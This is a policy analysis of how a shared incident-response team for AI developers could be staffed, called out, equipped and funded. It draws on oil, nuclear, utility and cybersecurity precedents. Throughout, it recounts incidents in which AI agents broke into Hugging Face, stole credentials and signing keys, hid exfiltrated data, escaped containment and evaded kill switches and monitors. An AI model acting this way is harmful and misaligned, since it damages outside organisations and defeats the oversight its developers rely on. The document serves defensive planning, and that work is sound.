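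Extra crews must shorten repairs on this scale, since a utility's own staff cannot fix thousands of broken lines at once. The time saved is much harder to measure, because no two storms do the same damage and utilities have helped each other for so long that there is no recent period without mutual assistance to compare against.

Three conditions also make it easier for electric utilities to share repair crews for storms. Forecasters see a hurricane coming days in advance, so crews can set off before it hits. Line workers can start quickly in an unfamiliar area because poles and wires work much the same way everywhere. Most utilities have a local monopoly over their wires, so a utility that sends crews to its neighbour is not helping a competitor win its customers.

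The industry later extended the idea to computer attacks. Electricity and gas companies in its Cyber Mutual Assistance programme volunteer to lend each other security experts, and they sign a confidentiality agreement when they join. The programme does not guarantee a response time, and no company has to send anyone. Companies can sensibly keep their experts if they fear the same attacker will target them next, but a victim therefore cannot count on help.

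### Computer security teams

In November 1988, a self-spreading program called the Morris worm overloaded thousands of computers on the early internet. Experts at several universities worked out how to stop it, but they had no agreed way to coordinate, and some sites had disconnected from the network that people were using to share the fix.

The US defence research agency DARPA responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff gave people a single place to report attacks and passed on warnings and fixes. *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), by NAIAC, a committee that advised the White House on AI, credits DARPA with getting basic capabilities running "within several months" by placing the team inside an existing research institute.

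The committee recommended that the US government do the same for AI by creating a rapid response team, also hosted by an existing institute, to catalogue incidents, test models and coordinate the response to threats. However, the several months it cited were the time DARPA took to set up the centre. That figure doesn't show how quickly the centre then dealt with attacks, or whether they would have lasted longer without it. The centre has handled real incidents since 1988, but its earlier and later response times would be hard to compare because each attack was different and the internet was growing so fast.

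Other countries and companies soon formed their own response teams, which then needed a way to find and trust each other. In 1990, some of them founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members from companies, governments and universities, including teams at rival firms. FIRST helps in an emergency because a team can contact its counterpart elsewhere and expect the person who answers to know what to do, but it has no responders of its own to send out. Some proposals for an AI information-sharing centre aim for something similar.

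The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private security firms to help respond to large incidents. The EU created it through the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, and gave its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million to run it for three years. ENISA signs contracts with the firms in advance, and national authorities and EU institutions can then request their help. The law allows up to 48 hours for a reply to a request, and a wait that long could remove much of the benefit of signing contracts in advance.

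### Promises, drills and real emergencies

The table below sorts the evidence by grade.

| Organisation | Promised time | Result in drills | Result in real emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWCC and HWCG | No fixed time in the Gulf | Well capped in roughly four to six days | No known use on a blowout |
| SAFER | Delivery within 24 hours | Two deliveries on time | No known use at a plant |
| FARN | On site within 24 hours | Exercises held | No reactor accident to respond to |
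| Utility mutual assistance | None | Not the main evidence | Frequent use after storms, with no baseline |
| CERT Coordination Center and FIRST | None | Not the main evidence | Constant use, with no baseline |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Reply within 48 hours | Too new to judge | Too new to judge |

Precise response times are available only for organisations that aren't known to have responded to a real emergency, not for those that have responded to many. This is partly unavoidable. A regulator can time a drill because it decides when the drill starts and what counts as finishing. Blowouts and reactor accidents are also rare, so shared equipment can sit unused for decades and still be worth having.

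The evidence supports only the claim that preparation removes steps that would otherwise take place during the emergency, such as building a device, buying a generator or negotiating a contract. The time saved depends on how long those steps would have taken.

### How much of this applies to AI

In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI and Hugging Face lost most of their time before anyone was ready to call for help. Oil and nuclear emergencies rarely involve this delay. Everybody could see Deepwater Horizon was burning, and BP knew the well was its own. The drills therefore measure mobilisation and containment, but not detection, escalation or attribution.

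*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) identifies further differences between AI and fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness. AI incidents do not fall into clear categories, which makes it harder to agree in advance what should trigger a response, and they leave less time to respond. The older fields also developed trust and common procedures over decades, often by learning from disasters, while AI developers need them before the worst incidents happen. Mengesha still thinks some of the older fields' methods can carry over, including advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent places to coordinate.

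#### Speed

A 24-hour delivery target would be too slow for many AI incidents. In July, the agents went from their first confirmed theft of Hugging Face's production secrets to administrator access across several internal clusters in about 18 hours. A security expert can start sooner than SAFER can deliver generators by truck and aircraft, because the expert can work from home. But the expert still needs permission, an account and some idea of how the victim's systems work, and each of these can take hours.

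The nuclear industry's phased response looks more useful as a model for AI developers than its delivery time. A developer would first need automatic shutdown tools already built into its systems, then its own on-call staff, and only then a shared team. The shared team would arrive too late to stop the first burst of activity but could still help with the investigation, which in July went on for weeks.

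The value of any time saved would also be distributed differently in an AI incident than in an oil spill. A leaking well releases roughly as much oil on the fiftieth day as on the fifth, so each day saved is worth about the same. An AI agent can do most of its damage in one night, so an hour saved at the start may be worth more than a week saved later.

#### Equipment that is mostly software

The delay in building a capping stack has only a weak parallel in AI. Once a useful program exists, a developer can copy it in minutes and rent computing power if the supplier has some to spare. When commercial models refused to analyse the July attack, Hugging Face found a substitute during the investigation, whereas capping Macondo took months. Storing software in advance is therefore unlikely to produce an improvement as large as the one from 87 days to five.

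#### Systems that differ

One capping stack can serve several companies because their wells mostly use standard fittings, and engineers can swap the fittings where they differ. AI developers have no such standard, so an expert visiting OpenAI from Anthropic or Google in July would have had little idea where to look.

Developers could agree on a few common features, such as a log format that outsiders can read, an emergency account that gives limited access, and a documented command for stopping a run. Each developer would also need its own version of the shared plan, just as each well does. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for particular scenarios, so that the authority running the registry could find gaps between the plans. He expects companies to resist such commitments because they limit managers' freedom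 to decide later.

One oil industry precaution seems especially worth copying. Closing a capping stack can raise the pressure enough to burst the well underground and send oil up through the seabed. Operators and the regulator now use a software tool to check for this risk before drilling begins. Officials told GAO that on at least 12 occasions an operator strengthened its design as a result. Saul, of Amazon Web Services, similarly advises organisations to work out in advance what they can isolate safely. The oil operators also fixed the weaknesses they found, and AI developers could do the same, which would help even if the shared response team never came.

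#### Unknown causes and simultaneous victims

When the source of an attack is unknown, FIRST is a better model than MWCC. A victim could send a hostname or stolen credential to a known contact at every developer and ask each to search its records. This needs very little equipment and could speed up attribution, which the oil and nuclear arrangements never had to do. It would work only if the victim had found a usable trace and the developers had kept the relevant records.

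Mutual aid is less reliable when one cause affects every member at once. A hurricane usually leaves some utilities untouched, and they can send crews. SAFER plans for an event that affects several plants by keeping enough equipment for up to four reactors. But if several AI developers rely on the same flawed software, they may all need their best people for their own response at the same time. A standing team that none of them employs would then be more dependable than a promise to lend staff, though it could still run out of people.

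#### Reasons to join

Mengesha argues that companies invest too little in shared preparation because they bear the costs while the benefits spread across society. The oil companies' behaviour is consistent with this. Few capping stacks existed before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though the technology was largely available. Within about three months of the explosion, four companies committed $1 billion to shared preparation, while the government was stopping them from drilling in deep water.

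The July 2026 intrusion has not yet had a comparable effect. The open letter that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August specified no amounts of money. Hugging Face's losses were far smaller than those from the Gulf spill, and no regulator requires developers to have access to emergency responders before it lets them train a model. The oil precedent suggests that such a requirement would persuade developers more than another appeal to cooperate, although the effect of the rule in that case cannot be separated from that of the disaster.

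#### Keeping the capacity current

BSEE concluded that well-capping skills could fade in eleven years. An AI response team's skills would go out of date much sooner, because the systems its members have learned will change even if the members stay. OpenAI rebuilt its package server only days before the July attack, so a responder's knowledge of the old one would already have been out of date.

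## Staffing the team and calling it out

AI developers change their systems so often that nobody outside a company can know its systems well for long. A shared team would therefore have to split the work with the affected developer's staff. The staff would handle jobs that need inside knowledge, and the team would handle those that mainly need experience of earlier incidents.

### Who does what

The table lists the roles that a response to a runaway agent would probably need. A shared responder is someone who works for all the participating developers and goes wherever the emergency is.

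| Role | Work during an incident | Could a shared responder do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident lead | Sets priorities and decides what to shut down | No, though the visiting team needs a lead of its own |
| Security forensics | Finds out how the agents got in, what they took and whether they still have access | Mostly |
| Alignment specialist | Reads the agents' transcripts and works out what they were trying to do | Partly |
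| Infrastructure engineer | Finds and stops runs, then isolates and rebuilds machines | No |
| Cloud liaison | Gets cloud providers and other online services to block accounts and keep records | Yes, once the developer authorises it |
| Lawyer | Works out whom the company must notify and what it may hand over | No |
| Communications | Warns the people affected and answers the press | Partly, by keeping contact lists and draft warnings |

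OpenAI's response in July 2026 shows some of what outsiders can do. It hired CrowdStrike's security experts, and staff from METR and Redwood Research worked out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. That investigation was alignment work, but METR and Redwood did it after the emergency, using transcripts OpenAI supplied.

To stop and rebuild the systems, OpenAI's responders wiped compromised machines, began rebuilding an entire cluster with its database and storage, and cut back the research network's outside connections. A visiting responder would not have known what other research depended on those systems. OpenAI also concluded that recognising new kinds of agent behaviour can take alignment, safety, security and training specialists working together, so sending one expert might not be enough.

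Lawyers and communications staff can matter as much as engineers. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian medical services portal without authorisation. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to notify the Australian government. Better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery, and someone with the authority to send a brief early warning might have shortened the 30-day delay. The workload is also growing. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' behaviour and expects its review to take months.

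### Four ways to keep people ready

| Arrangement | Likely time to start work | Cost between incidents | Familiarity with the affected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing team | Minutes | Highest, because salaries continue all year | High inside one developer, lower if several share the team |
| On-call arrangement | Minutes to an hour | Low, mainly extra pay and disrupted work | High if the people on call run the systems |
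| Retainer | Hours | A regular fee | Low, unless the firm visits often |
| Surge pool | A day or more | Recruitment, vetting and joint training | Different for each expert |

These estimates are rough because nobody appears to have compared the four arrangements in real AI incidents, and because firms rarely publish their retainer fees.

A developer's own on-call engineers are the obvious choice for the first hour because they know the systems and already have access. But they have other jobs, and a long investigation would wear them out, so a shared standing team could take over much of the forensic and transcript work after the first hour. Retainers suit skills that a developer needs a few times a year, such as recovering deleted files. A surge pool makes most sense for expertise that may go unused for years, such as the virology needed if a model helps someone make a pathogen.

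#### The cost of a seat

Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Someone on a 40-hour week who loses a fifth of that time to leave and training can cover 32 hours, so one seat needs 168 ÷ 32 = 5.25 people. A team of five would need overtime to cover the remaining eight hours each week.

Staffing all seven roles around the clock would take about 37 people. A shared team could instead staff three roles continuously (a team lead, a forensics expert and an alignment specialist) with about 16 people and put its cloud liaison on call. Spreading the staff across time zones would spare them night shifts, but it wouldn't reduce the number needed.

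A team staffed only during office hours would cost less, but it would cover less than a quarter of the week and would have missed all three of OpenAI's weekend alerts.

### How many teams to share

Sharing a team saves money because serious incidents are rare enough that one developer's own team would usually be idle. The following example uses illustrative round numbers to show how large the saving could be.

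Suppose six developers have two serious incidents a year each, and every incident occupies a team for three weeks. That makes 12 incidents and 36 weeks of work a year, so an average of 36 ÷ 52 = 0.69 incidents are open at any time. If incidents start independently of each other, the number open follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting unrelated events. The chance that exactly *k* incidents are open is e^(−0.69) × 0.69^*k* ÷ *k*!, which gives these results:

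| Incidents open at once | Share of the time |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 35% |
| Two | 12% |
| Three or more | 3% |

Two shared teams would therefore be enough about 97% of the time. If each developer had its own team, each team would be idle about 89% of the time. With three seats per team, the two shared teams would need about 32 people, while six separate teams would need about 95. Developers would need their own on-call engineers either way.

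The 97% figure overstates the protection two teams would give. A developer that calls for help needs a team right away, but about 15% of new incidents would start while two others were already open, leaving no team free. The developer might then wait a week or more. A third team would cut the share of new incidents with no team free to about 3%.

The result also depends heavily on how long incidents last. If each one took six weeks, two teams would be enough only 84% of the time. Three weeks may well be too short, since OpenAI had not published its technical findings on the July intrusion 30 days after the alert that led to the discovery.

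### When several developers need help at once

The calculation assumes that one developer's incident makes another's no more likely. Events in 2026 show how badly that assumption can fail.

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models for several competing developers. It has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. It typically tells a model to attack computers inside a closed environment. In some tests, a configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations. Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed a mistake by its testing partner.

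Anthropic's cases belong with the other two companies' cases. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson described all three companies' incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". In OpenAI's case, the model hacked a real website that had the same name as its fictional target. Four runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company because of a shared name. This OpenAI case is separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents had to defeat the isolation themselves.

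The August reports don't settle whether Google belongs on the list, because Google had not yet confirmed its own case.

A mistake by one contractor, Irregular, led to at least five incidents. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), published by the conservative US outlet The Blaze, relays Anthropic's account that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each at a different organisation. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI and Meta each disclosed at least one more incident. The true total may be higher, because Irregular published no count and would not say whether other clients were affected.

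Break-ins that happen on different days can still overload a shared team, because responders get busy when a company discovers an incident, and one company's disclosure can prompt another to look for incidents of its own. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. By 7 August, the Irregular cases at all three developers were public.

The 12 incidents a year in the staffing example could instead arrive in four groups of three, with each group sharing a cause. The average number of open incidents would still be 0.69, but two teams would be enough only 79% of the time. At least one developer in each group would have to wait.

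A shared cause can also reduce the work. One team could have examined Irregular's configuration for all three developers, leaving each to search its own records and warn its own victims. A shared team should therefore ask early whether a new call resembles one it is already handling. It would still need a surge pool, because the work on the victims' side grows with every break-in.

Irregular's staff would be natural recruits for a shared team because they have tested several developers' models. In this case, though, they would have been investigating their employer's mistake.

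### OpenAI's new response procedure

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a suspicious test did not need to stop, and it continued by default. OpenAI has since reversed that default for its most severe alerts.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new rule for responding to alerts from automated monitors. The monitors look for behaviour such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the monitors find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

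Requiring proof that an alert is false will sometimes stop harmless research. That seems acceptable for internal tests, which a developer can usually run again. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI is also writing rules to settle who may pause a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. In its technical report, it promises severity levels for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents. Those levels would have applied to the message board that staff saw in May. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer.

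#### The September test of the procedure

An incident on 20 September tested the procedure. An agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But Mediafax reports that the run stopped only after about two and a half hours.

That is far outside the 30-minute limit, even though detection and the first human response were both fast. Part of the problem may have been mechanical, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI revised its operating procedures afterwards. It also found other cases in which its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of escapes. In some of these, the monitoring had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign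 that it had not escaped.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a more reliable way to stop models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing more output. Once someone cancels the job, the model can produce nothing further for it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that if Control Room itself breaks down, all the models connected to it stop.

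This removes one source of delay, but the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. CIOL adds that other parts of a cancelled job can keep running without the model. In July, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Control Room could have stopped the agents from writing new commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to remove the script.

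### Activation, step by step

A shared team could borrow much of OpenAI's procedure. It could also draw on *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post that divides the first three days of a response among the developer, outside evaluators and government officials. Xiyue calls it an "early-stage proposal" and invites criticism, so it is useful mainly as a list of things to settle in advance.

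#### Making the call

Each developer would give the shared team a list of people who may call it out. The list should include the engineers on call, who shouldn't need an executive's permission, because AI agents may spend hours collecting passwords while the engineers wait for a manager to wake up. An unnecessary call would take only a few hours of the team's time.

The developers should also agree on which events require calling out the team. O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023 that developers set specific thresholds for a response and name the people who make the decisions. An agent reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated test would be a clear threshold, because responders can check whether it happened without first agreeing on what the agent intended.

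Victims also need a way to call for help, because they may not know whose agents are attacking them. The shared team could take their calls and pass the technical traces to every developer.

#### Acknowledging it

Someone on the shared team should confirm within a fixed time that they have taken the call. Fifteen minutes would be realistic for a team with staff awake at all hours. If no one confirms by then, the call should go automatically to a second person and then to the team's lead.

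Acknowledging an alert is a weak test of readiness. Someone was looking at OpenAI's September alert within 18 minutes of the agent's escape, but the run went on for more than two hours. The team should therefore also record when somebody decides whether to stop a run and when the run stops.

#### Preserving the evidence

Xiyue would spend the first six hours securing logs, recording which model versions were running, and saving the full record of the model's inputs and outputs. Responders would write down what they observed separately from what they think it means. This is good advice because a developer under pressure has an incentive to settle on a convenient explanation.

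In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations through files that agents had left on another company's service. OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what its agents had done if it had deleted the files.

However, collecting evidence mustn't delay containment. On 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's secrets within three hours of the alert. Xiyue suggests pausing access to the model where possible during the first six hours. For a runaway agent, that should be the first step, and responders should pause runs in a way that keeps their records.

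#### Deciding what to stop

The person on duty at the developer should be able to halt an internal test immediately. The shared team probably wouldn't have that power, because few companies would let a group funded by their rivals switch off their research. The team could still apply OpenAI's rule from outside. It would ask the developer to show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and record the name of anyone who lets the run continue without that evidence.

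Withdrawing a model that the public already uses is a harder decision, because hospitals or energy companies may depend on it and a sudden shutdown could also cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right in customer contracts to restrict a model, and to help customers plan a fallback. Xiyue would have outside experts assess the danger and government officials decide, between 24 and 48 hours after the incident begins, whether to halt access. That timetable could work for a gradual danger, such as a model that gives better weapons advice than its developer expected. It's much too slow for July's agents, which went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

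#### Handing over

A three-week response spans 63 eight-hour shifts, and knowledge can get lost at each change, the way OpenAI's staff lost track of the agents' message board. A written handover should state what responders have confirmed, what they suspect and what they still can't explain. Xiyue would also record investigators' disagreements and their confidence in each conclusion.

The shared team's work ends when the developer takes back full responsibility. Before that, a named person should approve any restart, because the agents in the July incident regained internet access soon after OpenAI resumed its tests.

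### Finding enough experts

A surge pool has to exist before the emergency because recruitment is slow. The most detailed plan is O'Brien, Williams and colleagues' *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It covers how the US government could bring in outside experts during a national security crisis. Most of its suggestions would also work for a team shared by companies.

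The Institute for Law & AI and its co-authors found that even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months. Security clearance adds to the delay, usually taking several months for Secret and sometimes more than a year for the highest level. Many AI experts in the US aren't citizens and can't get a clearance. Others own shares in AI companies, which can create a conflict of interest under federal rules, and most wouldn't sell them for a few weeks of government work.

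Their main proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together and call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. This is the only one of the report's six recommendations that the authors think might be enough on its own.

They also recommend retainer contracts that make experts available immediately, and crisis clauses in future government contracts. These would avoid some of the hiring rules but wouldn't supply every skill. To speed up clearances, agencies could pay for more investigators, accept each other's decisions and grant more interim clearances. The proposals would mainly shorten mobilisation, which matters most in long crises.

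Such a pool may be hard to call up because many of the best people already work for AI developers, which need them most during a crisis. The surge report acknowledges that companies may refuse to lend them. Job protection would stop an employer from punishing a reservist for leaving, but the employer would still have to manage without that person.

The pool's membership affects how many experts are available during an incident. Suppose the pool has 30 experts, five from each of six developers. An incident at one developer leaves 25 available. A shared cause like the Irregular mistake, affecting three developers, leaves 15. If all six developers use the same flawed software, there may be nobody left to send. If half the experts came from universities, research groups and security firms, at least 15 would remain even then.

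The surge report names Redwood Research, RAND and MITRE among the outside organisations with relevant expertise, and Redwood and METR have already investigated a serious incident. But these organisations are much smaller than the developers in this field, and each has its own work. The pool would have to pay them enough to keep spare staff, and those staff would need regular drills on developers' systems.

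The objection is strongest for infrastructure engineers. An outsider can learn to read another company's transcripts, but only the company's own staff know which server to switch off. Each developer would need enough of these engineers to work in shifts for several weeks, because a shared pool could not supply more.

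## Buying and funding response equipment in advance

Responders can lose hours if they have nowhere safe to open an attacker's files, or if the attacker can read the chat system they use to coordinate. Response equipment prevents such delays. An AI response team mostly needs software, access rights and reserved capacity on existing computers, unlike oil companies and nuclear operators, which store heavy machinery.

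### What to buy

| Equipment | Delay it removes | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved computing power | Waiting for machines that can analyse agents' logs | The shared team, for itself and for victims |
| Isolated analysis environment | Building a safe place to open malicious files | The shared team |
| Halting tools | Finding and stopping each run separately | Each developer |
| Restricted storage for model weights | Deciding where to put a dangerous model and who may open it | Each developer |
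| Bulk credential revocation | Cancelling stolen passwords and keys one at a time | Each developer and each likely victim |
| Independent communication lines | Setting up a channel the attacker can't read | Everyone, with one channel in common |

Agents leave more records than people can read, so responders may need AI chips to analyze them. Hugging Face found it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A developer already owns plenty of chips and mainly needs a rule that lets responders interrupt research to use them, but a victim may own none. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, reserving a server with eight AI chips for a year would cost 8 × $3 × 8,760 = $210,240, while renting it for a three-week investigation would cost 8 × $3 × 504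 = $12,096. A shared team should therefore prefer a contract that guarantees it a server within an hour, unless the guarantee costs nearly as much as reserving the server all year.

An isolated analysis environment is a group of machines with no connection to the company's network. Responders need one because the files they collect may be malicious and the logs may contain working passwords. Text in the logs can also mislead an AI model that reads them, so the model shouldn't be able to change anything outside the environment.

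The environment also needs storage for evidence. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine outside its network while stopping the intrusion. A team with storage ready can copy such logs before the machine's owner wipes them.

Halting tools have to work with each developer's own software, as OpenAI's Control Room does, so a shared fund could not buy one tool for everybody. It could, however, pay outsiders to test each company's tool.

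Restricted storage keeps a dangerous model away from people and agents who might run it. OpenAI locked down the weights of its internal research models by 23 July, three days after linking its investigation with Hugging Face's. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Storage prepared beforehand, with a short list of people who can open it, would have shortened this work, although OpenAI would still have had to find every copy.

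A bulk revocation tool has to replace signing keys as well as change passwords and cancel login tokens. A signing key is the secret that a system uses to mark login tokens as genuine. At both companies, agents stole a signing key and could then make new tokens whenever they liked, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out. Staff should practise using the tool, because replacing everything at once can lock out customers and break services.

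The July agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and got into it. Neither company reports that agents read the responders' messages, but a human attacker would have good reason to. A backup line needs accounts with a different provider and a login that doesn't depend on the company's systems. The line is probably the cheapest item in the table, but it works only if people already know where to find it.

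### How Hugging Face analysed its intrusion

The agents had split much of what they sent into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with hosted models, which run on their developers' own servers.

The company didn't initially name these models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. According to noze, their safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one.

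Hugging Face then installed GLM 5.2 on its own machines, using a compressed version that needs less memory. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, had released this open-weight model about a month earlier. With the model's help, the team worked out how the agents had scrambled their data, decoded most of it and built a tool for browsing what the agents had done.

Hosted models' safeguards therefore got in the way, and Hugging Face gives this as its reason for switching to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Another advantage it mentions is that the attackers' data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems. It does not explain why it chose GLM 5.2 over other open-weight models.

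The refusals may have caused less delay than some press coverage implied. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that the company used GLM 5.2 to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own account mentions the model only in connection with the forensic analysis. Hugging Face described the results of that analysis on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, and has not said that the refusals delayed containment. Refusals could delay containment in a longer attack, where responders need the analysis to learn which machines the attacker still controls.

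Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company under attack can't risk using tools that refuse to examine malicious files or get its account flagged. In its written disclosure, the company is more measured and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises security teams to plan their forensic tools around possible refusals. The centre tracks internet attacks and doesn't have the same stake in open models.

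### Approving defenders beforehand

A developer can also avoid these refusals by verifying defenders before an incident and relaxing its safeguards for them. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later added tiers with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, including Defense Access, which covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis by unapproved users.

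Approval during an emergency can come too late. On 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI announced that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval from Anthropic a few days after he applied. He wasn't responding to an emergency, and Anthropic might move faster in one, but the July agents were inside Hugging Face for only two and a half days.

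A shared team would make advance approval much easier. Developers could vet a few dozen responders once, who could then run the analysis for any victim that called. Otherwise, every potential victim would have to apply for approval separately.

Even approved users may run into refusals. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules barred anyone using the standard application from some activities, including writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An automated filter might flag a responder's reconstruction of a ransomware attack as the same activity. The team should check for such refusals beforehand by running logs from old attacks through every model it plans to use.

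Hosted models can also become unavailable for political reasons. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got around Fable's cyber safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision. A team relying on either model would have lost access through no fault of its own. Teams are safer with approved access to several hosted models and a tested open-weight model in reserve.

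#### The risk of misuse

Every approved account is also a target for theft. A human attacker who collected credentials as thoroughly as the July agents did could gain access to a model that would help with the next break-in. An approved user might misuse the model, or a criminal might pose as a security firm to get approval.

Developers have disagreed about how much of this risk to accept. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI tried to give many more verified defenders access to its cyber tools. Neither approach removes the risk, and limiting access to about 40 organisations would leave out most potential victims.

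David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued after the July attack that American models should have no limits on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. This makes sense for decoding logs, because an attacker can download GLM 5.2 too, so refusing mostly inconveniences defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. The argument is weaker for finding new software flaws if the best hosted models are well ahead of anything an attacker can download. Responders mostly need help with reading and decoding, so a developer could relax the safeguards on those tasks for them and keep the limits on finding new flaws.

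OpenAI combines more permissive access with stronger identity checks, monitoring for misuse and limits on approved uses. An emergency team could accept stricter conditions because it needs access only occasionally. Its account could stay disabled until the team is activated, work only from the isolated environment and expire when the case closes, so stolen credentials would be useless for most of the year.

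### Ways to pay

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal membership fees | Simple, with a predictable income | Small developers may not be able to afford them |
| Levy by size | Small developers can join | The largest may pay more than they gain |
| Retainers | Quick to arrange, with no new organisation | A firm may promise the same people to several clients |
| Insurance | Covers unpredictable costs, and insurers can demand safeguards | Pays for losses but doesn't put equipment in place |
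| Public money | Can cover victims who aren't members | Depends on budgets, and spares developers the cost |

A shared response team needs more than one funding method. Fees or a levy suit standing costs, such as salaries and software licences, because these are the same every year. Retainers suit services the team rarely needs, provided the contract specifies how many people the firm must keep available.

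Insurance works best as a supplement. Many cyber policies pay for outside investigators, and some insurers keep a list of approved firms that a customer can call immediately. However, since March 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. If a foreign government stole a developer's model weights, the developer's policy might not cover the loss.

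Public money makes the most sense for helping victims. A hospital can't be expected to join a developers' association in case a member's AI agent attacks it. The government could pay for help for the hospital immediately and later recover the cost from the developer responsible.

#### Two health funds

A fund also needs rules for releasing its money. Two international health funds created in response to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 took opposite approaches.

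The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, with a target of $100 million. WHO officials can release an initial sum within 24 hours, without first appealing to donors. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 8 May 2018, WHO announced $1 million from the fund the same day. The fund's weakness is that it needs regular refilling from voluntary contributions, which fell well short of the target in its early years.

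The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, launched in 2017, worked more like insurance. Investors bought bonds and similar contracts that provided up to $425 million of cover. They earned interest and lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions set in advance. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths and at least 20 deaths in a second country.

Another Ebola epidemic began in eastern Congo in August 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people. The insurance paid nothing because very few of them died outside Congo, although a separate cash fund provided about $61 million. Critics, including the former World Bank economist Olga Jonas, argued that waiting for deaths to accumulate defeated the purpose of emergency money.

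The facility was slow during COVID-19 too. Its conditions for a payout included a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak. The outbreak met the conditions on 31 March 2020, and the facility allocated about $196 million to 64 countries in late April, almost three months after WHO declared an international emergency. The World Bank closed the facility in 2021.

The conditions were strict because investors could not price the risk if an official could decide at any time to spend their money. The arrangement also offered far more money than WHO could usually release on its own authority. A fund for AI incidents could combine the two approaches. The person leading the response could spend a small, fixed amount immediately and account for it afterwards, but members would have to approve larger payments.

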